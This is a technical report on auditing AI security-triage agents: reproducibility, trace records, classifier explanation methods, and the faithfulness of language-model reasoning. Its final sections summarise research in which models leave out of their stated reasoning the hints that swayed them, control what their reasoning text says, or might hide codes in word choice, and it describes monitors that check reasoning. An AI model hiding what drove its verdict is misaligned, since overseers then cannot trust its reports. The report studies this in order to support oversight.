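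Even with temperature zero and a fixed seed, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. The order may depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the machine is processing. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows may differ. Yun and colleagues caution that these settings don't guarantee repeatable results from a hosted model. OpenTelemetry says only that requests with the same seed are "more likely" to return the same result.

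When an agent repeats an investigation, small differences build up, because one different search returns different records, which lead to a different next search. If each of 12 steps has a 98% chance of coming out the same way, the whole investigation has a 78% chance of doing so.

Eilertsen and colleagues measured how much verdicts varied by running their system 100 times with each model on the same alert and logs from a real attack. Google's Gemma 3 27B returned "malicious" 81 times, "uncertain" 15 times and "benign" 4 times, so two of those runs picked at random would agree only 68% of the time. GPT-5-mini returned "malicious" in all 100 runs, which shows that the problem is more serious for some models than others. On harmless logs, GPT-5-mini was just as consistent but not useful, because it returned "uncertain" in all 100 runs.

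To repeat a run exactly, a SOC would have to freeze:

- the model file, the software that runs it and the type of hardware
- the prompt, tool descriptions, settings and seed
- every search result and document the model received
- the date and time given to the model, since "the last 24 hours" means something else tomorrow

There are several ways to use these records, and they test different things.

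| Method | What runs again | What the SOC can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | Nothing. An investigator steps through the stored trace. | What happened the first time |
| Rerun with stored results | The model, with stored results in place of live searches | How stable the verdict is on the same evidence |
| Rerun on live systems | The model and all its searches | What the agent would recommend today |

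During a rerun with stored results, the model may request a search that it didn't make the first time, so there is no stored result to return. The software should then stop and log the difference, or run the search on a saved copy of the SIEM's data. It shouldn't return an empty result, which could make the agent more likely to close the alert.

A SOC that runs its own model can repeat a run almost exactly, though this usually makes the model slower. It can't do this with a vendor-hosted model, because it can save everything it sent and received but not the model, the vendor's hidden instructions or a record of the load on the vendor's machines. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites the problem of vendors updating hosted models without notice, so the version a company tested may not be the one it is using. Vendors also retire old versions, which nobody outside the vendor can then rerun.

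The SOC can still run the same case 20 times and report, for example, that the agent closed the alert in 17 of them. This describes how the available version behaves, but it doesn't show that the original run was typical, especially if the vendor has changed the model since. For the 02:14 alert, playback is more useful because the fault is visible in the line for Query 3.

### Testing whether the records are good enough

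The simplest way to find out whether a SOC can reconstruct past recommendations is to try. A team could make this an acceptance test before it buys an agent, using recommendations from a trial period, and repeat it after major updates:

1. Draw 60 alerts at random from the SIEM's list of alerts, most of them closed and some several months old. Drawing from the stored traces would overlook any recommendation that has no trace.
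2. Give them to someone who didn't build the agent and who may use only the stored records.
3. For each of the eleven fields in the table above, mark the record as complete, partial, missing or unreadable. Solozobov used a similar scale. A blank outcome is a gap only if someone has corrected the verdict elsewhere.
4. Compare the searches in each trace with the SIEM's own query log.
5. Rerun each case with its stored results, count how often the verdict matches and write down the cause of each mismatch.

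The last step follows a suggestion in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. The matching rate needs a realistic target, since a vendor-hosted agent won't reach 100%. An unexplained mismatch is more worrying than one the team can attribute to a new model version.

The team should measure how many traces are complete, not only how often each field is present. If each of eleven fields is present 97% of the time and they fail independently, only about 72% of traces will have all eleven. *Externalizing Requirement-to-Repair Artifacts as Observable Traces for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), which concerns AI that fixes software bugs, found a similar rate, with only 214 of 300 cases (71.3%) having all three groups of records it checked for.

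A random sample of 60 alerts is usually enough to reveal a common fault. If 5% of traces had a gap, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Finding rare faults requires a larger sample.

Some gaps in a trace matter much more than others. A team might accept an old trace without the tool descriptions, but should reject an agent if the records of its closed alerts lack query results or don't distinguish a failed search from one that found nothing. Many products will probably fail this test at first. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing and detached logs as normal in real deployments and concludes that public default settings aren't ready for an audit.

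### Storage, privacy and retention

The text itself takes up little space. AIDA processes about 34,000 tokens per alert, or 136 KB at roughly four bytes per token. At 10,000 alerts a day, that comes to about 500 GB a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. The true figure could be lower, because agents send much of the same text to the model repeatedly and the SOC needs to store it only once. It could be far higher if the software saves full search results before shortening them for the model. The integrity records add little. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, mostly on synthetic data, each event took up 512 bytes, including all the hashes.

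Privacy is harder to manage than disk space. The trace in the invented case holds an employee's travel plans and sign-in times, and other traces will contain email text or passwords that someone typed into a command. The traces are effectively a second copy of the SIEM's most sensitive data, and engineers who maintain the agent may be able to read them without having access to the SIEM. For production systems with large or sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the span. The SOC can then let engineers see times and errors while restricting who can read the content.

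Storing a reference to the logs instead of a copy saves space, but once the SIEM has deleted those logs, the trace may show that the agent read 61 records but not what was in them. The SOC should therefore copy the records the model received into the trace's own protected store, at least for alerts that the agent closed, because escalated alerts usually have a case file already.

How long a SOC should keep these records depends on how late it tends to discover intrusions, which can be well after the EU AI Act's six-month minimum retention period. Keeping them longer means holding more personal data, so a SOC could, for example, keep the full content for a year and then only the versions, queries, record counts and verdicts. Even then, the query arguments may need trimming, since they often contain names and addresses.

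*aiAuthZ* can delete sensitive content even though its log is append-only, because it encrypts the content and includes only the content's hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted content, keeps the entry and adds a new entry to record the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and confirm that the agent made a search at 02:15, without seeing whose account it was about.

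A SOC can also destroy the encryption key instead of the content, but deleting a single entry's key may not be enough. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, a master key for each batch generates the keys for individual entries, so deleting an entry's key achieves nothing while the master key exists. They don't promise that erasing keys satisfies the GDPR, which depends partly on the country and on what remains readable. A time and a tool name, for example, may be enough to identify the only employee who was traveling that night.

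## Explaining a classifier's score

In the invented case, the classifier gave the 02:14 alert a score of 0.90. An engineer can reproduce that score from the trace, but that doesn't explain why the score was 0.90 rather than 0.20. To find out, a SOC can either use a classifier simple enough for people to read or run a separate program that explains a complicated classifier's scores.

### A model that people can read

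Suppose the classifier used only two features (input measurements): whether the country was new for the account (A) and whether the download was unusually large (B). A four-row table would then show its score for every possible input.

| New country (A) | Large download (B) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 |

A new country alone raises the score by 0.20 and a large download alone by 0.30, but together they raise it by 0.80. Anyone who reads the table knows as much about this classifier as its developer does.

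Real classifiers are rarely this simple. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) tests one that adds up the results of 100 decision trees, each with up to 31 endpoints, which is too much for anyone to follow by eye.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should avoid black box models when mistakes could do serious harm. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, users don't know which explanations are in the other 10%.

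Rudin also argues that a model doesn't have to be complex to be accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, simple and complicated models often perform about equally well. For example, COMPAS, a commercial program used in the US justice system, uses more than 130 inputs to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Three rules about age and past crimes predict this just as accurately.

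Sign-in hours and download sizes are structured data of this kind, but raw packets and log text aren't. In *AI/ML for Network Security* (2022), Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues consider it generally impractical to replace complex models with readable ones for network data.

Roy and Minu found that a linear model scored almost as well overall as three more complicated models but missed most attacks of two rare types. They trained all four on 3.6 million records of connections in a test network of smart devices, using 55 features of traffic behavior. On a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, the complicated models scored about 92.6%. The linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, scored 90.6%. But it caught only 29% of brute-force attacks, against 93% for the 100-tree model, and 46% of attacks on a device messaging protocol, against 89%.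 Those two types made up about one in 1,000 attack records, so they hardly affected the overall score.

A linear model with 55 weights isn't very readable, and Roy and Minu didn't test short rule lists. A SOC should still train a readable model first and compare it with the complicated one on each type of attack. If the complicated model catches important attacks that the readable one misses, the SOC needs a separate explanation of the complicated model's scores.

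### Shapley values and SHAP

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It calculates how much each feature moved an alert's score away from the average, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who produced it together.

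The method starts with the average score and reveals the alert's features one at a time, noting how much each changes the score. Because the order matters, it averages over every possible order. Using the scores in the table, with 0.10 as the starting point, there are two orders:

- A first: A adds 0.20, then B adds 0.60.
- B first: B adds 0.30, then A adds 0.50.

The share for A is (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35, and the share for B is (0.60 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.45. Adding both shares to the starting value of 0.10 gives 0.90.

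With *M* features, the share for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average score given only the features in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only this formula satisfies three conditions for additive explanations. The shares and the starting value must add up to the score, a missing feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

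In the table, 0.30 of the increase comes from the combination of A and B, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each. An analyst who sees only the shares, 0.35 and 0.45, therefore can't tell that neither feature looked very suspicious alone. The shares also divide the score rather than the probability of an attack. Unless someone has corrected the score for local conditions, a share of 0.45 doesn't mean that the download made an attack 45 percentage points more likely.

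Thirty features have more than a billion possible subsets, so software usually avoids evaluating them all. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast for every model. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, scores a sample of feature combinations and fits a weighted linear model to the results. Tree SHAP is a faster version for models built from decision trees.

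### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, answers a more local question: which features matter most to the score of alerts similar to this one? It works in five steps:

1. Make many copies of the alert with some features removed at random.
2. Ask the classifier to score each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
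4. Fit a linear model to the scores, using only a few features.
5. Show that model's weights as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes

Σ π(*z*) [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) ]² + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the classifier, each *z* is a copy, π(*z*) is its closeness to the original, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity.

For the invented alert, suppose the original counts fully in LIME's fit, a copy with one feature removed counts half as much, and a copy with both removed counts a quarter as much. LIME then gives A a weight of 0.40 and B a weight of 0.50. Its linear model predicts a score of 0.87 for the alert, slightly below the classifier's actual score of 0.90.

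Those weights depend on how quickly a copy's influence falls as it differs more from the original. If all four combinations count equally, LIME gives 0.35 and 0.45, the same as the Shapley values in this small example. If only those nearest the original count, the weights approach 0.50 and 0.60, which is how far the score drops when each feature is removed alone. Whoever sets up the tool chooses this setting, and an analyst reading the result probably won't know about it.

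Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier's behavior is far from linear even near the alert, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME can estimate how well its linear model fits, so a SOC should show that estimate next to the weights.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model would have returned a different score if certain inputs had been different and the rest had stayed the same. Suppose the SOC escalates alerts that score 0.50 or more. Either of two changes would have kept the invented alert below that threshold. It would have scored 0.40 if it had come from a familiar country, or 0.30 if the download had been ordinary.

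Software finds a counterfactual *x′* for an alert *x* by minimizing

λ ( *f*(*x′*) − *y′* )² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where *y′* is the desired score and *d* is the distance between the two alerts. It raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. The paper suggests measuring distance as

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, a measure of how much that feature usually varies. Suppose the score falls below 0.50 when the download shrinks from 4.2 GB to 1.2 GB. The distance for that change is 30 in a department where the deviation is 0.1 GB, but only 2 among video editors with a deviation of 1.5 GB. The formula fails for rare yes-or-no features. If fewer than half of all sign-ins come from a new country, the deviation is zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

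The choice of distance measure can change the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts law students' grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam result and race. When the goal was to lower one student's predicted grade to the average, a simple distance measure produced an earlier grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. The measure above left the earlier grade average unchanged and lowered the exam result from 48.0 to 32.4.

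A counterfactual is easy to read, even for analysts who don't know how the classifier works. But a feature that one counterfactual leaves unchanged may still have affected the score, because another counterfactual might change it. An attacker could also use counterfactuals to find out how to get a lower score, so the SOC should restrict access to them.

### The same alert with a different comparison group

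An ordinary classifier can't score an alert with a feature missing, so when SHAP hides a feature, it substitutes values from other alerts. The SOC or its vendor chooses which alerts to use.

The earlier calculation compared the employee with colleagues who seldom travel. Suppose the software uses frequent travelers instead:

| Features known | Average score, ordinary colleagues | Average score, frequent travelers |
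|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| New country (A) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Large download (B) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Share for A** | **0.35** | **0.075** |
| **Share for B** | **0.45** | **0.575** |

Frequent travelers often sign in from new countries, so when the software fills in the country from their records, it usually inserts a new one. The average score for a large download is therefore already 0.80, and learning that the country really was new raises it only a little.

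The classifier, the alert and the score are the same in both columns, but the new country's share of the increase drops from 44% to 12%. Both explanations are correct. They differ because one compares this sign-in with an office worker's and the other with a traveler's. An analyst who doesn't know which group the software used could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the new country.

Training data is often a poor comparison group. If half the training alerts were attacks and the classifier was calibrated on them, the average score is 0.50, so the shares explain only the remaining 0.40 of a 0.90 score. The SOC should store the comparison group's version with each explanation. Otherwise a routine update could change an old alert's explanation without anyone knowing why.

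### Features that move together

Many security measurements rise and fall together. Suppose the classifier also receives the number of packets, which grows with the size of a download, and treats either measurement as enough to indicate a large download. It gives every real alert the same score as before, but the Shapley values become 0.40 for the new country and 0.20 each for the download size and the number of packets. The new country now ranks first only because two measurements split the credit for the download. Adding the shares of related features before ranking them would put the download level with the new country at 0.40.

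Related features also make it harder to fill in missing values. A common shortcut is to treat features as independent, so the software may test an alert with a 4.2 GB download in a dozen packets. No such alert exists, so the classifier's score for it means very little.

Lundberg and Lee's original definition avoids this by averaging only over cases that fit the known features. But it can credit a feature the classifier never uses, because that feature is related to one it does use. Rudin describes a similar error with COMPAS. The news organization ProPublica imitated the program with a linear model that depended on race, then concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. In a SOC, an explanation might likewise attribute a score to an employee's department when the classifier used only working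 hours.

### Repeated runs and disagreement between methods

Kernel SHAP and LIME both try random variations of an alert, so two runs can explain the same score differently. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke et al., 2019) tested six explanation methods on four neural networks that detect malware or vulnerable code, and measured how much the top features overlapped between runs on the same input. The results contradicted Ribeiro and colleagues' description of LIME as fairly robust to this randomness.

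For a detector of malicious PDF files with 135 features, the top ten features from repeated runs overlapped by 45% on average with LIME and 41% with SHAP. For a detector that reads the full instructions of Android apps, the top 50 overlapped by 4% with LIME and less than 1% with SHAP. LIME would probably be steadier with more variations, since it used only 500 per explanation and some of those apps had more than half a million inputs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's fitting process. Tree SHAP avoids this variation between runs because it calculates each feature's share of the score without random sampling.

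Explanation methods may disagree even when each gives a stable answer. Warnecke and colleagues show an example of code that writes past the end of a memory area. Integrated Gradients, a method that uses a neural network's internal calculations, highlighted the command that fills the memory. LIME highlighted a later copy command and marked the command that fills the memory as evidence against a vulnerability.

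To compare the methods' accuracy, the researchers removed the features each method ranked highest and measured how fast the detector's score fell. Methods with access to the network's internals generally did best, and SHAP did worst on average. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, tested nine methods on log anomalies, malware and manipulated images. They also found large disagreements between methods, and that those using the network's internals did better.

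That advantage doesn't help every SOC, because a vendor may not give customers access to the model and these methods don't work on decision trees. The removal test's results also depend on what value replaces a removed feature. Warnecke and colleagues set most removed features to zero, which works reasonably well when zero means "absent". But for download size, 0 GB is a real measurement that may itself affect the score.

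Some inputs got no useful explanation. For a harmless Android app, SHAP gave every feature a value of zero. Few features made an app look malicious and many made it look harmless, so randomly changing a harmless app rarely changed the verdict. The detector classed at least 5% of variations as malicious for only 31% of the harmless apps in that dataset. A SOC may have the same trouble with low-scoring alerts, which analysts are also the least likely to check.

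### A high share doesn't identify a cause

Feature attribution describes how the classifier behaves, not what happened on the network. If the attacker had connected through a server in the employee's home country instead of a new country, the score would have dropped to 0.40, but the attacker would have taken the data in the same way.

A correct explanation can also hide missing data. Suppose the classifier counts remote-access sessions, and the count is zero because the collector stopped at 01:50. SHAP might show "no remote-access sessions" as a reason for a lower score. That would accurately describe how the classifier reached its score, but it would reassure the analyst even though any sessions after 01:50 would have gone unrecorded.

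Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate explanations so that they no longer reflect how the model works.

### Detectors that had learned the wrong thing

Explanations have been most useful in finding models that learned quirks of their training data instead of signs of attack. Jacobs and colleagues built a program called Trustee for this purpose. It explains a whole model with a decision tree:

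1. Ask the model to classify its own training data.
2. Train a decision tree on a sample of the answers.
3. Find cases where the tree disagrees with the model, add them to the data with the model's answers, and train another tree.
4. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that agrees with the model most often, and cut it down to the branches that cover the most cases.
5. Repeat the whole process, then choose the tree that agrees most with the others.

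One neural network examined with Trustee separates VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee reproduced all the network's decisions on the test data with a decision tree that checked just three bytes. The network had learned to recognize the recording format from these bytes, which had nothing to do with encryption. Most VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, so the same position held different kinds of information in the two groups.

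But the tree was only a partial explanation. When the researchers altered those three bytes, the network's accuracy didn't change, because it used other shortcuts nearby. Its accuracy fell to about that of random guessing only after they randomized the first 128 bytes. An explanation can therefore match every verdict in a test and still miss most of what the model relies on.

Jacobs and colleagues also studied a detector for Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into revealing data from its memory. The detector worked perfectly on the original test data, which contained only three examples of the attack. In the recorded attacks, the connection always stayed open between messages. When the researchers generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed each connection after the server replied, the detector caught none of them.

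A third model had 4,480 features, each a single bit or a marker for a missing one, and almost perfect test results. Its tree relied on "time to live", a counter that falls each time a packet passes through a router. In the training data, attacks came from outside the network and harmless traffic from inside, so the counter indicated where a packet came from. On traffic from a university campus, the model caught none of 1,344 denial-of-service connections and about 14% of the port scans. Some of the campus labels may be wrong because another detection program supplied them, but labeling errors can't explain a result this bad.

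The researchers could study only models with public code and data, and they warn that these few cases don't represent the whole field. They also point out that finding no shortcut doesn't prove that a model is sound. Trustee needs an expert who can recognize when a feature makes no sense.

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) later used Trustee to repair training data. Trustee again exposed reliance on time to live. The researchers changed how they collected the data and trained new models, which then relied on another accidental feature, the initial window size in the server's replies. After another round of changes, they saw no more obvious shortcuts. LIME and SHAP had also given results consistent with reliance on time to live, but the researchers considered those results insufficient to establish it.

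Feature attribution can still provide the first clue that a classifier relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which had no connection with either subject.

Roy and Minu show that the problem persists in recent data. In their 2026 test, 99.5% of attack records outside one category came from a single machine, and each type of attack had its own recording period. Adding timestamps raised the 100-tree model's score from 92.6% to 99.3%, but the time of day or date of a recording wouldn't help the model detect the same attack next year.

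Their test also shows why engineers should check a suspected shortcut by experiment. Removing network addresses and other device identifiers from the full feature set changed the model's score by only 0.3 points, even though the single attacking machine had made addresses look like the obvious shortcut. When they also removed port numbers and application details, performance improved by about four points, but results varied so much between runs that the size of this gain is uncertain.

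These findings matter for alert triage because Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small share of the studies they reviewed had evidence from real SOCs. A SOC that buys a classifier with excellent benchmark results should ask which features produced those results.

### Debugging a model or judging one alert

The evidence supports using explanations to debug a classifier much more than using them to decide a single alert. An engineer can look at thousands of explanations, so random differences between them tend to average out. If time to live keeps ranking as the top feature, the engineer can remove it, retrain the model and test it on another network, losing some time if the explanations were misleading.

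A night-shift analyst has a few minutes to judge an alert using one explanation of the classifier's score. That explanation may depend on a comparison group the analyst never sees, and another method might give a different one. The analyst can't retrain the classifier to check. If the explanation wrongly makes the alert look harmless, an attacker may stay in the network.

Research priorities don't match this difference. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and classified 75 security studies. It found that 58% aimed to help people who use a model's output, while about 22% supported those who design models. Only 14% of cases included user studies, so most researchers never measured how analysts responded.

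An explanation can still help an analyst decide where to look. If it attributes a large share of the score to a download, the analyst has a good reason to open the log and see which files left the company. Those files, unlike the share, are evidence about the alert, so a SOC shouldn't let anyone close an alert just because its explanation seems harmless.

### A short test before using an explanation tool

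A SOC can test an explanation tool on about 200 past alerts, half of them with low scores.

1. **Remove the top features.** Replace each alert's three highest-ranked features with typical values and score it again. Then do the same with three features chosen at random. If the score changes by about the same amount in both cases, the tool isn't finding what the classifier uses. Related features should be replaced together, since one can stand in for another.
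2. **Repeat with small changes.** Run the tool again with a different random seed, then with a download of 4.3 GB instead of 4.2 GB, then with comparison data from another month. If the score hardly moves, the top five features should stay mostly the same. With 30 features, two random lists of five would overlap by 17% on average, so an overlap of 40% is better than chance but still poor.
3. **Compare methods.** Explain the same alerts with SHAP and LIME, using the same comparison group where possible. If they name different top features, use the removal test to see which features change the score more. If that doesn't settle it, the SOC should leave the explanation off the analyst's screen.

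When a feature looks like an accident of the training data, the engineer should retrain without it and test on alerts from another period or network. The engineer should then run the explanation tool again, because the new model may rely on another shortcut.

The SOC should report results for high- and low-scoring alerts separately. A tool could pass the test for alerts scored 0.90 but return nothing useful for those scored 0.05, and an average over all 200 alerts would hide that failure.

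## Checking the reasons a language model gives

A SOC needs a separate program such as SHAP or LIME to explain a classifier's score, whereas a language-model agent writes its own explanation. In the invented case, the rationale was "The employee is traveling. No suspicious remote access found." An analyst can read that in a few seconds, but it needs checking as much as the verdict does because both come from the same model.

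### Four things people take for an explanation

Besides giving a rationale, many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The agent may also cite log records. People with access to the model itself can measure its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text.

| Material | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons the agent offers, in a form that someone can check | Whether those reasons affected the verdict |
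| Reasoning text | Intermediate steps, including doubts that the rationale omits | Whether the model used those steps, and what it worked out without writing anything |
| Citations | Where to find the evidence | Whether the evidence supports the claim, and whether other records contradict it |
| Activations | Which concepts the model represents as it reads and writes | Whether any of those concepts caused the verdict |

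A SOC that rents a vendor's model usually can't measure its activations and may not see its reasoning text. Davies and Bearman (2026) acknowledge in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers have legitimate reasons to keep the raw text private. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

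### Adding a hint to the question

Researchers can't look up the true reason for a model's answer, so they create one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, assume that the hint caused the switch.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biases to the prompt, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention it. The result contradicts a picture that *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* calls naive, in which the question leads to the reasoning text and the text leads to the answer.

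In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning text. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning text that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length isn't a good sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs on 498 questions. The reasoning text mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models didn't consistently mention the hint more often.

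Models mentioned the hint 79.4% of the time when it was an answer key obtained without authorization, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim that they had chosen the same answer before. This is worrying for SOCs because agents often read senior analysts' notes and earlier verdicts on similar alerts. If one of these decides an agent's verdict, the agent may well give a different reason.

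These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of a mention, and possible changes to the model between the two studies explain the higher figure. Even on the same 10,276 cases, a second method of judging the text raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Differences between models within one study are more informative than any single percentage.

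Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answers, using a cruder keyword search. Hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, although brevity may explain some of the gap, since answers to multiple-choice questions can be short. An analyst who sees only the rationale may miss an influence that the reasoning text shows plainly, so a SOC should store that text if the vendor supplies it.

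### Newer models write less of their reasoning down

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning text is less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra writes less of it, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. In one set of health questions, a change made by the testers shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning text gave an "independent-looking rationale" instead of mentioning the change. But on the same questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than its predecessor's did. A SOC therefore can't assume that the reasoning text is always more faithful than the final answer.

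Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning text. When that text was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a tester told it to think about anything except the question, it described a sunlit desk and a mug and still answered correctly. Nobody in a SOC would give that instruction, but the example shows that when a question is easy, the written reasoning may have little to do with the answer.

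Davies and Bearman write that Anthropic's system cards consistently report some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's past models, but that its reasoning text is still legible.

Hint tests also catch only one of the three kinds of unfaithful reasoning that Davies and Bearman distinguish. In that kind, the model makes up a justification for an answer it has already reached. In the second kind, the model needs to write the text to reach its answer, but the text doesn't describe what the model computes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of math solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, because the model corrected the mistake without writing the correction. Researchers look for this second kind by damaging the text and checking whether the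 answer gets worse.

The third kind is a hidden code in the choice or order of words. Rewording the text would destroy such a code, so a drop in performance after rewording is a warning sign. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden codes in Astra. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer publishes results from a full set of tests for all three kinds.

### When the reasoning text is still informative

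Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests make reasoning text look worse than it is. An explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, they say, because no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They sampled many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance was nearly 90% for one small model but below 50% for two others. When the hint was metadata or a visual mark, sampling more explanations hardly raised the chance.

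The 90% figure offers little reassurance to an analyst, who reads only one explanation. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶). It may be fair to call an explanation that omits the hint "incomplete", but the analyst still doesn't learn what decided the verdict.

The AI evaluation organization METR offers a stronger reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which examines whether reasoning text contains enough information to monitor a model, even if it isn't a full account. The hints in Anthropic's experiment were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to math problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers instead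 of multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

Some clues were too complicated for a model to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found three in which the reasoning text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate model that read only the problem, the reasoning text and the answer detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

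METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3, all from 2025, and used an unnatural prompt to make them rely on the clues. But OpenAI reported similar findings for Astra, which doesn't seem able to hide its reasoning when a task requires it to reason in writing.

The reply probably applies better to long investigations than to quick triage. An agent that reconstructs an intruder's path through five machines must track many events, and its reasoning text should show most of that work. In quick triage, a model can conclude in a single unwritten step that a foreign sign-in is harmless because there is a travel record. The 02:14 alert needs only this kind of triage, as do many of the alerts that a SOC would most like to close automatically.

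### Whether a rationale predicts other verdicts

A faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Other models predicted the answer to the second case, first without the explanation for the first case and then with it. The researchers measured

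gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is some of the best evidence that a model's explanations of itself contain real information.

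But about 6% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, and its explanation cited the principle of avoiding active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to steer into the men.

Most of these cases were short descriptions built from a table of facts, so they resemble alerts more closely than exam questions do. None concerned security, so a SOC can't assume its own agent's rationales are misleading at the same rate.

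### Removing the travel record

A SOC can test its own agent by removing evidence instead of adding a hint. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes the basic method, which is to delete the part of the input that may have influenced the answer and see whether the answer changes. If the agent still recommends closing the 02:14 alert without the travel record, its recommendation didn't depend on that record.

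One rerun isn't enough to show whether the record matters. Suppose the agent closes this alert 90% of the time with the record and 40% of the time without it. The record matters, but in a single rerun without it, the agent still has a 40% chance of closing the alert. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that both a model's answers and its explanations can vary between runs, and advises against treating one run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

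The SOC should therefore run both versions many times and estimate

P(close | record) − P(close | no record)

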